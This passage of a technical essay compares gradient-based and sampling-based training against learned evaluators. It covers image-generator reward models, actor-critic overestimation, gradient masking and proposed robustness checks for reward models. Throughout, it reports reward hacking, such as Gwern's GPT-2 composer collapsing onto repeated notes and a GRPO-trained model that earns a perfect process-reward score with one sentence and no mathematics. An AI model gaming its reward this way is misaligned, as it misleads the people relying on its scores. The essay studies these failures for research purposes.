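where t is the number of denoising steps left, γ is a discount below 1, and KL measures how far this step has moved from the original generator's. The discount gives early steps less weight, because their effect on the finished picture is harder to predict.

Each step in SQDF is random and the gradient passes through that randomness, so SQDF meets the "same random policy" condition better than DRaFT with DDIM does. When Kang and colleagues trained on HPSv2, SQDF had the highest alignment and diversity at equal reward. They also added KL penalties of varying strength to DRaFT and DDPO. SQDF still had the better trade-off on most measures, so the penalty alone doesn't explain its advantage.

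A second experiment limited how many times each method could query the aesthetic score. PPO trained directly on the queried scores. SQDF and an older pathwise method, SEIKO, fitted a network to the scores collected so far and backpropagated through it. All three methods used a KL penalty. The table gives averages over three runs, and higher is better in every column. SEIKO and SQDF each have two versions, which differ in how they estimate the fitted network's uncertainty.

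| Method | Input gradient? | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | Yes | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO-UCB | Yes | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | Yes | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| SQDF-UCB | Yes | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

PPO raised the aesthetic score least, yet its pictures matched their prompts about as badly as SEIKO's. SEIKO raised the score faster per query, and PPO may have lost the most prompt alignment of the five methods for each point of aesthetic score it gained. PPO's exact rank is uncertain because its ImageReward score varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 1.30). The gap between the two pathwise methods is much larger than any gap between SEIKO and PPO.

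Some of SQDF's advantage comes from ordinary trade-offs. Without the store of earlier pictures, the aesthetic score rose from 7.87 to 8.06 and diversity fell slightly. Without the discount, the aesthetic score was also higher, but alignment and diversity dropped significantly. The consistency model, however, raised the aesthetic score from 7.10 to 7.87 with only a small loss of diversity. All the alignment measures are learned evaluators, so they may share errors. Kang and colleagues also tested their own method against other people's. Still, a pathwise method reached the highest proxy score in the table with the least damage to the other measures, which would be hard to explain if following the gradient caused the damage.

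### Collapse without the gradient

Policies trained by sampling also hack their reward models. Hong and colleagues' image generators learned to produce garish colours without using the reward model's gradient. Some of the most vivid examples come from text and music.

Between November 2019 and January 2020, the writer Gwern trained the language model GPT-2 to compose folk tunes in a text notation, and described the project in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. He rated about 7,400 pairs of tunes by hand, trained a reward model on the ratings, and used PPO to optimize GPT-2 against the reward model. Then he rated the new tunes, retrained the reward model, and optimized GPT-2 again, repeating this cycle about 23 times.

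The runs kept diverging, at first within about 3,000 steps and later after as many as 9,000. When a run diverged, the composer typically ended up producing a single kind of tune, often one repeated note, which the reward model rated highly. Not every run got that far, since some crashed and Gwern stopped others at the first signs of collapse. When he marked the repetitive tunes as losers and retrained, the next run would collapse into a new repetitive tune. With a stronger KL penalty, the run stayed steady for a long while but still collapsed abruptly. In a final blind test, he preferred the trained composer's tunes to the original model's in only 93 of 210 comparisons.

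In Gwern's explanation, the reward model scores each tune alone, so it can't penalize a policy for repeating one. If some string always gets the maximum score, producing only that string maximizes the reward, and the expected gradient pushes the policy toward doing so whether it is trained by backpropagation or by sampling. This might also be why DRaFT and DDPO both lost diversity in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

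As a remedy, he proposed dropping the policy, representing each tune as a list of continuous numbers, and changing those numbers by gradient ascent on the reward model's score. He expected this to be faster than PPO but conceded that it might find adversarial tunes too. Ascents from, say, eleven random starting points would probably find several different adversarial tunes at once, whereas a PPO run took a day or more to find one. Finding them faster would let him rate them all and retrain the reward model sooner.

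He didn't test the proposal, and he noted a likely obstacle, which is that the optimized numbers may not correspond to any sensible text. His failures may also be due more to the reward model than to PPO, since he suspected that 7,400 ratings were too few.

Newer reward models have similar weaknesses. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, from April 2026, describes a search that uses only sampled scores and still finds meaningless text that reward models rate highly. Sampling can therefore also find the flaws that look most like adversarial examples, where the reward model makes a mistake no person would make.

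Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model straight on human comparisons, so there is no evaluator to differentiate or query. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. A penalty on long answers changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not remove the overoptimization.

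These cases show that policies can learn to hack without the evaluator's gradient. None of them includes a pathwise run on the same task, so they don't establish whether the gradient affects how quickly policies hack.

### How to separate speed from direction

A decisive experiment would apply Gao and colleagues' design to a single image generator. A large reward model would replace human raters in labeling pairs of pictures, and a smaller one would be trained on those labels as the proxy. People would also rate a sample of the pictures, in case the two reward models share errors. The generator should need only about four denoising steps, so that backpropagating through all of them is stable and takes little compute.

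Four versions of training would start from the same weights, with the same optimizer and trainable weights and without any denoising loss or KL penalty:

- sampling-based training, with noise at every denoising step
- pathwise training through all the steps, with the same noise
- pathwise training through the last step only, with the same noise
- pathwise training through all the steps, with noise only at the start

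Before training, the researchers could average many gradient estimates from each of the first two versions at the same weights. The two averages should point in the same direction. If they don't, either the code has a bug or the reward model is too rough for the theorem to be useful in practice.

During training, researchers would measure the gold score at regular intervals and plot it against both GPU hours and the proxy score. If the gradient affects only speed, the first two versions will have the same curve against the proxy score, and the pathwise one will peak in fewer GPU hours. If truncation causes the high-frequency noise, the version that backpropagates through only the last step will peak at a lower gold score than the one that uses all the steps. If missing noise is the cause, the version with noise only at the start will peak at a lower gold score than the one that uses all the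 steps.

The sampling-based version might also peak higher than the pathwise version, although the two have the same average gradient. If so, the most likely reason is that its noisier updates keep it away from narrow errors. Adding artificial noise of the same size to the pathwise updates would test this directly. The comparison would then be worth repeating with Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO, which adapt GRPO to image generators, because Zhang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both used older PPO-based methods.

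## Do actors trained through a critic behave the same way?

Robot controllers trained through a critic also learn to take actions that the critic overrates, even when an action is only a few numbers. The harm depends largely on whether the robot can try those actions during training. A controller that can learn only from a fixed dataset may fail completely. But if a penalty keeps its actions close to the recorded ones, following the critic's gradient often works better than ignoring it.

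### How one overrated action spreads

Researchers call a policy that learns from a critic an actor. Many actors follow a rule called the deterministic policy gradient. If the actor has weights φ and takes action a = π(s; φ) in state s, the rule changes the weights along

average over states of (∂π/∂φ)ᵀ · ∂Q/∂a

The factor ∂Q/∂a is the critic's gradient with respect to the action, with the state held fixed, so this is pathwise training with an action in place of an image. The theorem behind the rule concerns the true expected return, which is unknown in practice, so the actor follows the gradient of a learned critic.

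Unlike a frozen reward model, the critic keeps training, partly on its own predictions. Observing a full return takes a whole episode, so DDPG, a well-known algorithm of this kind, trains the critic after every single step toward the target

y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor such as 0.99. Slowly updated copies of the critic and the actor, called target networks, compute the second term. Only r and s′ come from the environment. The rest is the critic's estimate of the value of the action the actor would take next.

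Suppose a robot passes through states A, B and C, and only its push in state C earns a reward. A push of 0.5 earns 1 and a push of 0.9 earns nothing, but the critic values the second at 2. If following the critic's gradient leads the actor to 0.9, the target for the step from B to C becomes 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, where 0.99 is the discount factor. Once the critic fits that value, the target for the step from A to B becomes 0.99 × 1.98 = 1.96. If another route from A is really worth 1.5, the actor now chooses the route through B instead, which earns nothing.

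Small errors also add up. Suppose that in every state the actor finds an action that adds an error of e to the error already in the target. The total error b then satisfies b = e + γb, so b = e/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step grows to 10.

The critic's errors don't have to be too high on average for this to start. If ten actions are equally good and the critic's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the action with the highest estimate is overrated by about 1.5 on average. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove a similar result for gradient steps. They compare a small step along the learned critic's gradient with an equally small step along the true one. Writing Q̂ for the learned critic and Q for the true value,

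Q̂(critic's step) ≥ Q̂(true step) ≥ Q(true step) ≥ Q(critic's step)

The outer inequalities hold because each gradient is the steepest direction for its own function. The middle one is an assumption that the critic doesn't underestimate the truly better policy on average. Together they imply that the critic overestimates the policy produced by its own gradient. The argument works for any number of action dimensions. The overestimate from one step may be tiny, but it raises later targets, which can reinforce the same bad action.

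### Overestimation in DDPG and its repair in TD3

To test this in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million steps on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d, whose actions consist of three and six numbers respectively. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes that started in states the robot had visited. They call the overestimation very clear, but they plot the gap without stating its size.

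A further test on Hopper compared training the critic alone with training the actor on it too. With the actor fixed, the value estimates converged whether the target networks changed slowly or quickly. When the actor also trained, quickly changing target networks made the estimates diverge. In this test, learning from its own predictions didn't make the critic diverge unless the actor was also trained to maximize those predictions.

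Their repaired algorithm, TD3, makes three changes to DDPG. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. It updates the actor once for every two critic updates. It also adds a little random noise to the next action in the target, so that neighbouring actions get similar values. This noise is meant to keep the deterministic actor from overfitting to narrow peaks in the critic's estimates, and is similar to Kim and Sim's flattening.

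The table shows the average return at the end of training over ten trials, for TD3 and for versions without some of the changes.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the lower of two critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without noise in the target | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
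| Without all three | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

Removing the lower-of-two rule reduced the return by 44% on Hopper, 43% on Walker2d and 80% on Ant. Removing the noise reduced it by 28% on Hopper, 12% on Walker2d and less than 1% on Ant. If adversarial spikes were the main problem, removing the noise would probably have had a larger effect. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of spikes, because taking the lower of two estimates also removes any spike that only one critic has.

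Fujimoto and colleagues also ran PPO, the sampling-based method. Its best average return was higher than a retuned DDPG's on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, with 1,083 against 889 on Ant. But TD3, which follows a critic's gradient as DDPG does, reached 4,372 on Ant. Much of DDPG's trouble therefore seems to come from the critic's errors, which TD3 reduces, rather than from following a critic's gradient.

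TD3 remains a common starting point. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on it and describes how overfitting to peaks in the value estimate also makes the actor explore other actions less efficiently.

### Accurate values with poor gradients

A critic can be nearly right about values and badly wrong about slopes, like the score x + 0.1 sin(100x) from the previous section. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, point out that standard training fits the critic's values, while the actor uses only its gradient. They prove that the error in the actor's update direction is at most

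L/(1 − γ) × average length of ∂(Q − Q̂)/∂a

where L limits how fast the actor's output can change with its weights. The size of the value error doesn't appear in this bound. A critic that overestimates every action by 50 still gives a perfect gradient, so the average gap that Fujimoto and colleagues measured isn't harmful in itself. The harm comes from overestimating some actions more than others.

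D'Oro and Jaśkowski's algorithm, MAGE, trains the critic's gradient directly. This requires the derivative of the target with respect to the action, which depends on how the action changes the next state. MAGE therefore trains another network to predict the next state and backpropagates through it. Fitting gradients alone led to degenerate critics, so MAGE keeps the ordinary value error as a second term in the loss.

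On simulated robots, MAGE learned at least as fast over the first 100,000 steps as a control that used the same kind of next-state predictor but trained its critic the usual way. It also at least matched two versions of TD3. So ordinary critics probably have gradients poor enough to slow their actors' learning. But a poor gradient can push an actor toward actions the critic overrates or in useless directions, and learning curves don't show which happened.

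### With and without fresh data

In online reinforcement learning, the actor tries its chosen actions in the environment. When the robot in state C pushes with 0.9 and earns nothing, the critic's estimate falls from 2 toward 0, and the targets for B and A then fall too. By choosing overrated actions, the actor collects the data the critic needs to correct its estimates, somewhat as adversarial training collects a classifier's mistakes.

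The correction can be slow, which may be why DDPG overestimates even online. In Fujimoto and colleagues' setup, the program stores every past step and trains on 100 random ones per update. Halfway through a run of a million steps, it has stored 500,000, so the critic trains on a new step about once every 5,000 updates. Unless the episode has ended, the target for that step still includes the critic's estimate for the next state. But the actor keeps taking similar actions, so evidence against an overrated one builds up.

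In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is fixed and the actor can't test its actions. This resembles design optimization from past records, except that the critic's errors also enter its later training targets. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an actor that can produce unfamiliar actions the critic wrongly rates very highly will learn to do so, and in the offline setting the errors accumulate with each round of training.

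Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, showed this by training SAC, an actor-critic algorithm with a stochastic actor, on a fixed set of HalfCheetah steps recorded from an expert policy. The robot's returns were negative, while the critic's estimates were so large that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale. Adding more of the same data did not fix this. According to the tutorial, the return in such runs first improves and then falls sharply, the same pattern as overoptimization of a reward model.

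Kumar and colleagues also varied the quality of the data. Unmodified TD3 often did well on data from a random policy but failed on data from a near-optimal one. A random policy takes all actions with equal probability, so no action is unfamiliar to the critic. The two cases differed in which actions the critic had trained on. In both, the actor followed the critic's gradient and its actions had the same number of dimensions, so neither of these factors can explain the difference in results.

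*Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests why expert data is so difficult. An expert's actions in a given state are all similar and have nearly the same value, so a critic trained on them can become almost flat across all actions. Noise then partly determines which action gets the highest estimate, and a penalty on steepness would do little to prevent this.

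As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose BEAR, which restricts the actor to actions that are reasonably probable in the dataset but lets it choose freely among them. On data from a partly trained policy, BEAR beat unmodified TD3 by a large margin, so TD3's own corrections for overestimation were not enough without fresh data.

Kumar and colleagues and the tutorial both attribute the offline failure to distributional shift, meaning that during training the critic has to score actions unlike those in its data. Their explanation doesn't rely on the input gradient or on a similarity to adversarial examples. The tutorial notes that the same problem occurs without a separate actor, when a program picks the action with the highest estimate.

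Conservative Q-learning, one of the remedies in the tutorial, resembles adversarial training. It lowers the critic's estimates for actions chosen to maximize them and, in its better-performing version, also raises the estimates for recorded actions. Trabucco and colleagues' pessimistic models for design optimization work in much the same way.

### When following the critic's gradient works better

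If a critic's gradient led mainly to errors, an offline actor would do better to ignore it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested three ways of turning the same critic into a policy:

- AWR, or weighted regression, imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those the critic rates highly. It maximizes the average of e^(αA) · log π(a|s), where A is the action's estimated advantage over the state's value.
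- DDPG+BC follows the critic's gradient but includes a behaviour-cloning term, which rewards it for keeping the recorded actions likely. It maximizes the average of Q(s, π(s)) + α log π(a|s).
- SfBC samples several actions from a policy that imitates the data and takes the one with the highest estimate. This is best-of-n for actions.

They trained each critic first, without an actor, so the error from an actor choosing an overrated action could not spread through the critic's training targets. DDPG+BC did better than AWR or about as well in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and critic, over 15,488 runs in total. The table shows six of the combinations, including the exception, with scores measured in the simulated environment.

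| Task | Critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Ant in a maze, chosen goals | CRL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Kitchen tasks | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Ant in a maze, single task | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Manipulation from camera images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

(IQL, SARSA and CRL are three ways to train a critic using only recorded actions.)

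Park and colleagues give several reasons for this. AWR only copies, so its actions stay within the range of the recorded ones, while DDPG+BC can move somewhat beyond them to actions with higher estimates. AWR also learns mostly from a few examples when its weights are uneven. A step with a weight of e^10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e^2, and the policy overfits to the heavily weighted steps. Because its weights are always positive, AWR can make every recorded action more likely, including the bad ones.

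They also tried changing the actor's choice at test time by a single step along the gradient of the frozen critic:

a ← a + β ∂Q/∂a

This is the same computation as one step of an attack on the critic, except that the gradient doesn't pass through the actor's weights. Yet it improved the robots' performance on many tasks, as scored by the simulated environment. Because those scores didn't come from another learned evaluator, shared errors can't explain the improvement. A critic's gradient can therefore point toward better actions, at least over short distances.

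The gains from DDPG+BC over AWR were largest on the exploratory datasets, which cover a wide range of actions. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that an unrestricted actor can do well on random data. However, Park and colleagues tuned the strength of the behaviour-cloning term separately for each task and amount of data, so their results show how well the gradient works with a well-chosen limit. Developers who train image generators often can't measure true quality easily enough to find such a limit.

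### Guiding a trained policy

Expressive robot policies now often resemble image generators. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a flow model only to imitate recorded actions. Flow models are related to diffusion models, and this one turns noise into an action over several steps. When the robot acts, they use the critic's gradient to steer each step, much as classifier guidance does in image generation.

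The result depends on where the gradient is computed. The simplest option is to apply the critic to the half-finished, noisy action, although the critic was trained only on finished ones. In a one-dimensional example, Zhou and colleagues defined the critic by the distance to the best action, so it made no errors. Guidance computed from noisy actions still led to the wrong action at every strength they tried. Backpropagating through the remaining denoising steps is more principled, but small changes to the noisy action greatly changed the gradient's direction. Some failures of gradient-based training may therefore come from how the gradient is computed rather than from flaws in the evaluator.

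The QGF method estimates the finished action directly from the noisy one and computes the critic's gradient at that estimate. It then adds this gradient to the step without multiplying by the derivative of the estimate with respect to the noisy action. Leaving out that derivative worked better than including it, although in image generation one might hope that such derivatives would filter out harmful parts of the gradient. The imitation policy still pulled each step toward familiar actions.

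QGF outperformed earlier test-time methods on offline benchmarks with high-dimensional actions, and was competitive with the best methods that train an actor on the critic. Zhou and colleagues also note that best-of-n can require too much compute to be practical when actions have many dimensions, as the earlier dimension calculation suggests.

### Small action spaces and slow ratings

Most of the overestimation in these experiments occurred with small action spaces, where the input gradient has little advantage over sampling. DDPG's critic overestimated even on Hopper, where each action consists of only three numbers.

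An actor can end up exploiting a learned model's errors even when each action is a single number. In an example from *RAMBO-RL* (2022), the recorded actions lie between −0.3 and 0.3. SAC, trained on a learned model of the environment, settled on an action near 1, where the model was wrong. After the model was retrained to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, SAC settled on about 0.3 instead. The difference between an action of 1 and the recorded actions is easy to see, unlike the change in an adversarial photograph.

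Actor-critic failures are therefore good evidence that maximizing a learned evaluator's score finds inputs it overrates, but weak evidence that image generators hack their reward quickly because the gradient has an entry for every pixel. These failures also involve a feedback loop, because the critic's errors enter the targets it is later trained on. A frozen reward model has no such loop, so overrating one picture doesn't change its scores for others.

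In another respect, a generator with a frozen reward model is like an offline actor. It can produce any number of new pictures, but nobody rates them, so the reward model's errors remain. A simulated robot gets a real reward at every step, but human raters can't give feedback that often. Occasional new ratings may not be enough, since Gwern's composer kept collapsing despite them.

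## If gradient ascent fails, is the evaluator robust?

An evaluator that withstands gradient ascent isn't necessarily robust. Gradient ascent fails if the evaluator has no errors within reach, but it also fails if the input gradient is zero, random or misleading. In the second case, the errors remain, and a policy trained on sampled scores can still find them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and many people who tried to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples mistook it for robustness.

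### Hiding the gradient

*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes a classifier that rates a photograph as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the photograph slightly changes these percentages, so the gradient shows how to make "cat" more likely. If the classifier reports only the word "airplane", a tiny change has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero, but the classifier still gives the same wrong labels to the same pictures as before.

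Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for techniques that produce a model without useful gradients. They got around such techniques by training a substitute network to imitate the protected network's labels. The substitute has a usable gradient, and images that fool it often fool the protected network too.

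One of their experiments shows how to tell masking from robustness. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, using images attacked in a single gradient step with changes of 0.15 per pixel, and then tested it with changes of 0.3. Attacks fooled it 10% of the time when they used its own gradient and 39% of the time when they used the substitute's. The network's own gradient should be the better guide, so training had apparently made it misleading. When they trained with changes of 0.3 instead, the rates were 0.9% and 1.3%. That network looks robust to single-step attacks, but Goodfellow and Papernot note that multi-step attacks usually still fool networks trained this way.

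Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three ways in which a defence can make gradients useless:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong, for instance because the defence rounds the colour values.
- Stochastic gradients differ from one run to the next, because the defence randomly changes the network or its input.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink toward zero or grow out of control, because the computation is very long.

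"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient less useful to an attacker, for example through rounding or randomness. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The attacks used a smooth approximation of any rounding step when computing the gradient, and averaged the gradient over several runs when a defence was random.

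In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) ran several of their tests without using the gradient. Their method, SPSA, changes the image slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compares the two scores, and averages the result over many directions. The table shows the accuracy of several defended classifiers on attacked photographs. The thermometer row comes from Athalye and colleagues, and the others come from Uesato and colleagues.

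| Defence | Why the gradient is unhelpful | Accuracy under the weaker attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones) | Discrete values | 50% | 0% |
| JPEG compression before classifying | Rounding | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 36% | below 1% |
| PixelDefend (makes the picture more typical before classifying) | Very long computation | 75% | about 10% |

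For comparison, Uesato and colleagues tested an adversarially trained classifier. Its accuracy was 47% under a gradient-based attack and 51% under SPSA. For only 0.2% of images, SPSA succeeded and the gradient-based attack failed. This is what one would expect if the gradient is a good guide and the classifier's robustness is real, though Uesato and colleagues call the result far from conclusive.

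### A rounded score

Suppose a generator controls a single number t, the strength of a picture's colours, and people like pictures best at t = 0. The reward model's underlying score is 0.62 + 0.001t, which overrates strong colours, but the model outputs this score rounded down to one decimal place. The rounded score is flat at t = 0 and almost everywhere else, so its gradient is zero there. Pathwise training that starts at t = 0 therefore never changes t, and the score stays at 0.6.

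The reported score rises to 0.7 at t = 80. If a policy draws t from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 50, about 5.5% of draws get that far. Best-of-64 therefore finds a score of at least 0.7 with a probability of

1 − 0.945⁶⁴ ≈ 97%

Sampling-based training learns from these draws too. The reported score jumps by 0.1 at t = −120, −20, 80, 180 and so on. If the policy raises its mean by a small amount, the average score rises by that amount times 0.1 times the sum of the probability densities of t at the jumps. That is 0.00100 per unit of t, the same as the slope of the unrounded score. Rounding therefore removes the whole pathwise gradient but almost none of the gradient that sampling-based training follows.

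SPSA can also recover the slope if its steps are large enough. Steps of 10 in either direction both give 0.6, which suggests a slope of zero. Steps of 100 give 0.7 and 0.5, and the difference of 0.2 over a distance of 200 gives the correct slope of 0.001.

Rounding isn't a useful safeguard for pathwise training because it also blocks real improvements. The generator wouldn't learn to produce stronger colours even if people did prefer them.

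A locally flat score can also mislead anyone who measures robustness from local changes. Kim and Sim's sharpness would be zero for a small enough distance, even if the reward model is easy to exploit. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) makes a similar objection to CLEVER, which estimates how large a change is needed to fool a classifier.

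### Other ways to mask a reward

A language model used as a judge often returns a verdict such as "yes", or a rating from 1 to 5, which has the same effect as rounding. Ackermann and colleagues' judge gave such ratings, and a policy trained on samples still learned to fool it.

A developer can recover a gradient by using the judge's probability of "yes" instead of the verdict, but probabilities saturate. If the probability is p = σ(h), where h is the network's raw output, its slope with respect to h is p(1 − p). This slope is 0.25 at h = 0 but 0.000045 at h = −10, so a very bad picture gets almost no gradient although it has the most room to improve. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) avoids the problem by using the raw output. Reward models trained on comparisons, such as ImageReward, normally output h, so saturation is mainly a problem with judges.

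Gradient ascent can also fail because of the generator, even if the evaluator's input gradient is good. Suppose a reward model overrates pictures with the object in the centre. A generator trained with DRaFT-LV might never exploit this error, because the last denoising step hardly affects layout, while one trained at every step on sampled scores could. Likewise, Kim and Sim's flattening leaves the reward model unchanged, so another optimizer can still find its errors.

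### Shrinking the gradient is not enough

Some masking only makes the gradient smaller. If a developer multiplies every score by one millionth, plain gradient ascent with the same step size becomes a million times slower. But Adam divides by the root mean square of recent gradients, which cancels the factor, so training proceeds much as before. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient is also unaffected.

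Adam's rescaling stops working for extremely small gradients. Adam adds a constant to the divisor, usually 10⁻⁸, so gradients far below that give smaller steps, and the computer rounds the smallest gradients to zero. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities, seems to have worked partly in this way. *On Extensions of CLEVER* describes it as making the gradient vanish numerically.

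Adam also rescales the average gradient over a batch rather than each picture's gradient, so it does not change the pictures' relative influence. In the saturation example, a picture at h = 0 still has about 5,500 times as much influence as an otherwise similar one at h = −10.

### Checks for a reward model

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking in a classifier. Developers could adapt them to a reward model as follows.

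| Test | Result that suggests masking |
|---|---|
| Run the same gradient ascent with more steps | Many steps give a lower score than one step |
| Search the same set of outputs with best-of-n or another gradient-free method | The search finds higher scores than gradient ascent |
| Optimize outputs for another evaluator, then score them with this one | They score higher than outputs optimized for this one directly |
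| Allow larger changes, for instance by weakening the KL penalty | The score hardly rises |
| Start from a bad picture and allow any change | The ascent ends below the score of the best picture already known |

The last test needs adapting for reward models, which have no fixed target score. An attack on a classifier should always succeed if it can change the picture without limit, because it could replace a dog with a cat. With the same freedom, an optimizer working against a reward model should score at least as high as the best known picture, because it could in principle turn any picture into that one.

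These tests measure only how well gradient ascent raises the score. A picture with a high reward may actually be good, so people still have to rate the results.

The tests are also better at detecting masking than at ruling it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers have come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs don't cover every case. A failed gradient-free search is weak evidence of robustness if the output has many dimensions, since Uesato and colleagues estimate that such methods are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones. Searching only a few directions that the generator can easily produce would make the gradient-free test stronger.

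Adversarial examples made for one model can fail to fool another for reasons unrelated to robustness. Uesato and colleagues tested a classifier that first passes each picture through a denoising network. It kept 75% accuracy on images made to fool the classifier without the denoiser, but its accuracy fell to 0% on images made by following the gradient through both networks.

Researchers still skip such checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) criticizes the evaluation of a defence called Sabre, in which a 100-step attack did worse than a single-step attack and nobody had tried a gradient-free attack.

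Masking can also be partial, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for measuring its degree. Uesato and colleagues define a classifier's "obscurity" to an attack as its true worst-case error minus the error the attack finds. A rough equivalent for a reward model is the highest score any method reaches minus the score gradient ascent reaches, which is at least 0.1 in the rounded example. Any such measurement is a lower bound because the true maximum is unknown.

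### Tests on language reward models

No published study seems to have run this whole set of tests on a reward model for images or text. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues come closest in *Reward Under Attack* (2026). They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a maths problem. In one experiment, they took eight flawed solutions to competition problems and used gradients to choose up to 100 extra tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise the score. In another, they used GRPO to train a small language model on the scores alone.

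| Process reward model | Score of the flawed solutions | With 1 / 50 / 100 added tokens | Score reached by GRPO | Accuracy under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 / 0.576 / 0.954 | above 0.8 | at most 3–4% |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.222 / 0.352 / 0.346 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.355 / 0.354 / 0.437 | 1.0 | 0% |

Qwen-7B was not robust, even though the tokens added by the gradient search only lowered the score it gave. A policy trained with GRPO reached a perfect score within 100 steps. It had learned to answer every problem with one sentence that promised to solve it step by step and contained no mathematics.

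GRPO did better without the reward model's gradient than the search that used it, which looks like one of the warning signs. But the two methods searched different sets of outputs. The gradient search could only insert tokens before a flawed solution, while GRPO could leave the solution out. Qwen-7B's overall score is the lowest score of any step, so one bad step is enough to keep it low. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this is why the gradient search failed. The model may reliably give wrong steps low scores and still overrate an answer that contains no wrong steps. Testing whether its gradient is also misleading would require a sampling-based search that could only insert tokens in the same way.

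Bukharin and colleagues explain why attacks are a poor measure of robustness for language reward models. Attacks are difficult because text is discrete. Developers also measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers, so an attack has to produce a misranked pair rather than a single bad answer. They write that the only known reliable measure is how long a policy can train before reward hacking occurs. But measuring this requires costly human evaluation, and people can easily miss small failures.

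In their own results, how often an attack succeeded depended greatly on the method. The table gives the share of attacks in which the reward model preferred the attacking answer but people preferred the other one. None of the three methods used the input gradient.

| Reward model | Replacing words with synonyms | Training a policy on the reward for too long | Training a policy to find errors |
|---|---|---|---|
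| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

A developer who tried only synonyms would have concluded that all three models were fairly robust. Testing whether attacks transferred between the two Nemotron models would have been just as reassuring, because attacks on one did not work on the other.

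The time until hacking also depends on how the policy is trained. With the rounded reward model, a policy trained by pathwise methods would never start hacking, while one trained on samples would start almost at once. The time therefore means little unless the training method is known, and a developer testing an evaluator's robustness should try both kinds of training.

Bukharin and colleagues used two tests on the reward models they had retrained to resist attacks. After two rounds of retraining, their search for errors no longer succeeded. That alone could have meant only that the search had become too weak, but ordinary policies also trained for much longer on the new reward models before hacking them. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so it would barely have shown the difference. Both of their tests relied on sampled scores, so a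 search that follows the gradient might still find errors they missed.

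## Where does the comparison with adversarial examples fail?

A classical adversarial attack slightly alters one photograph, without changing its content, so that a fixed network misclassifies it. Training a policy on a reward model differs on each of these points. Some of the differences weaken the claim that reward hacking is a kind of adversarial attack, while others only change what the exploits look like.

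### The content can change, and improve

An attack leaves the correct label unchanged, so its whole gain in score is error, whereas a policy may produce something better. Write the evaluator's score as r = q + e, where q is the true quality and e is the evaluator's error. A small step of size η along the input gradient changes the quality by about

Δq = η(|∇q|² + ∇q·∇e)

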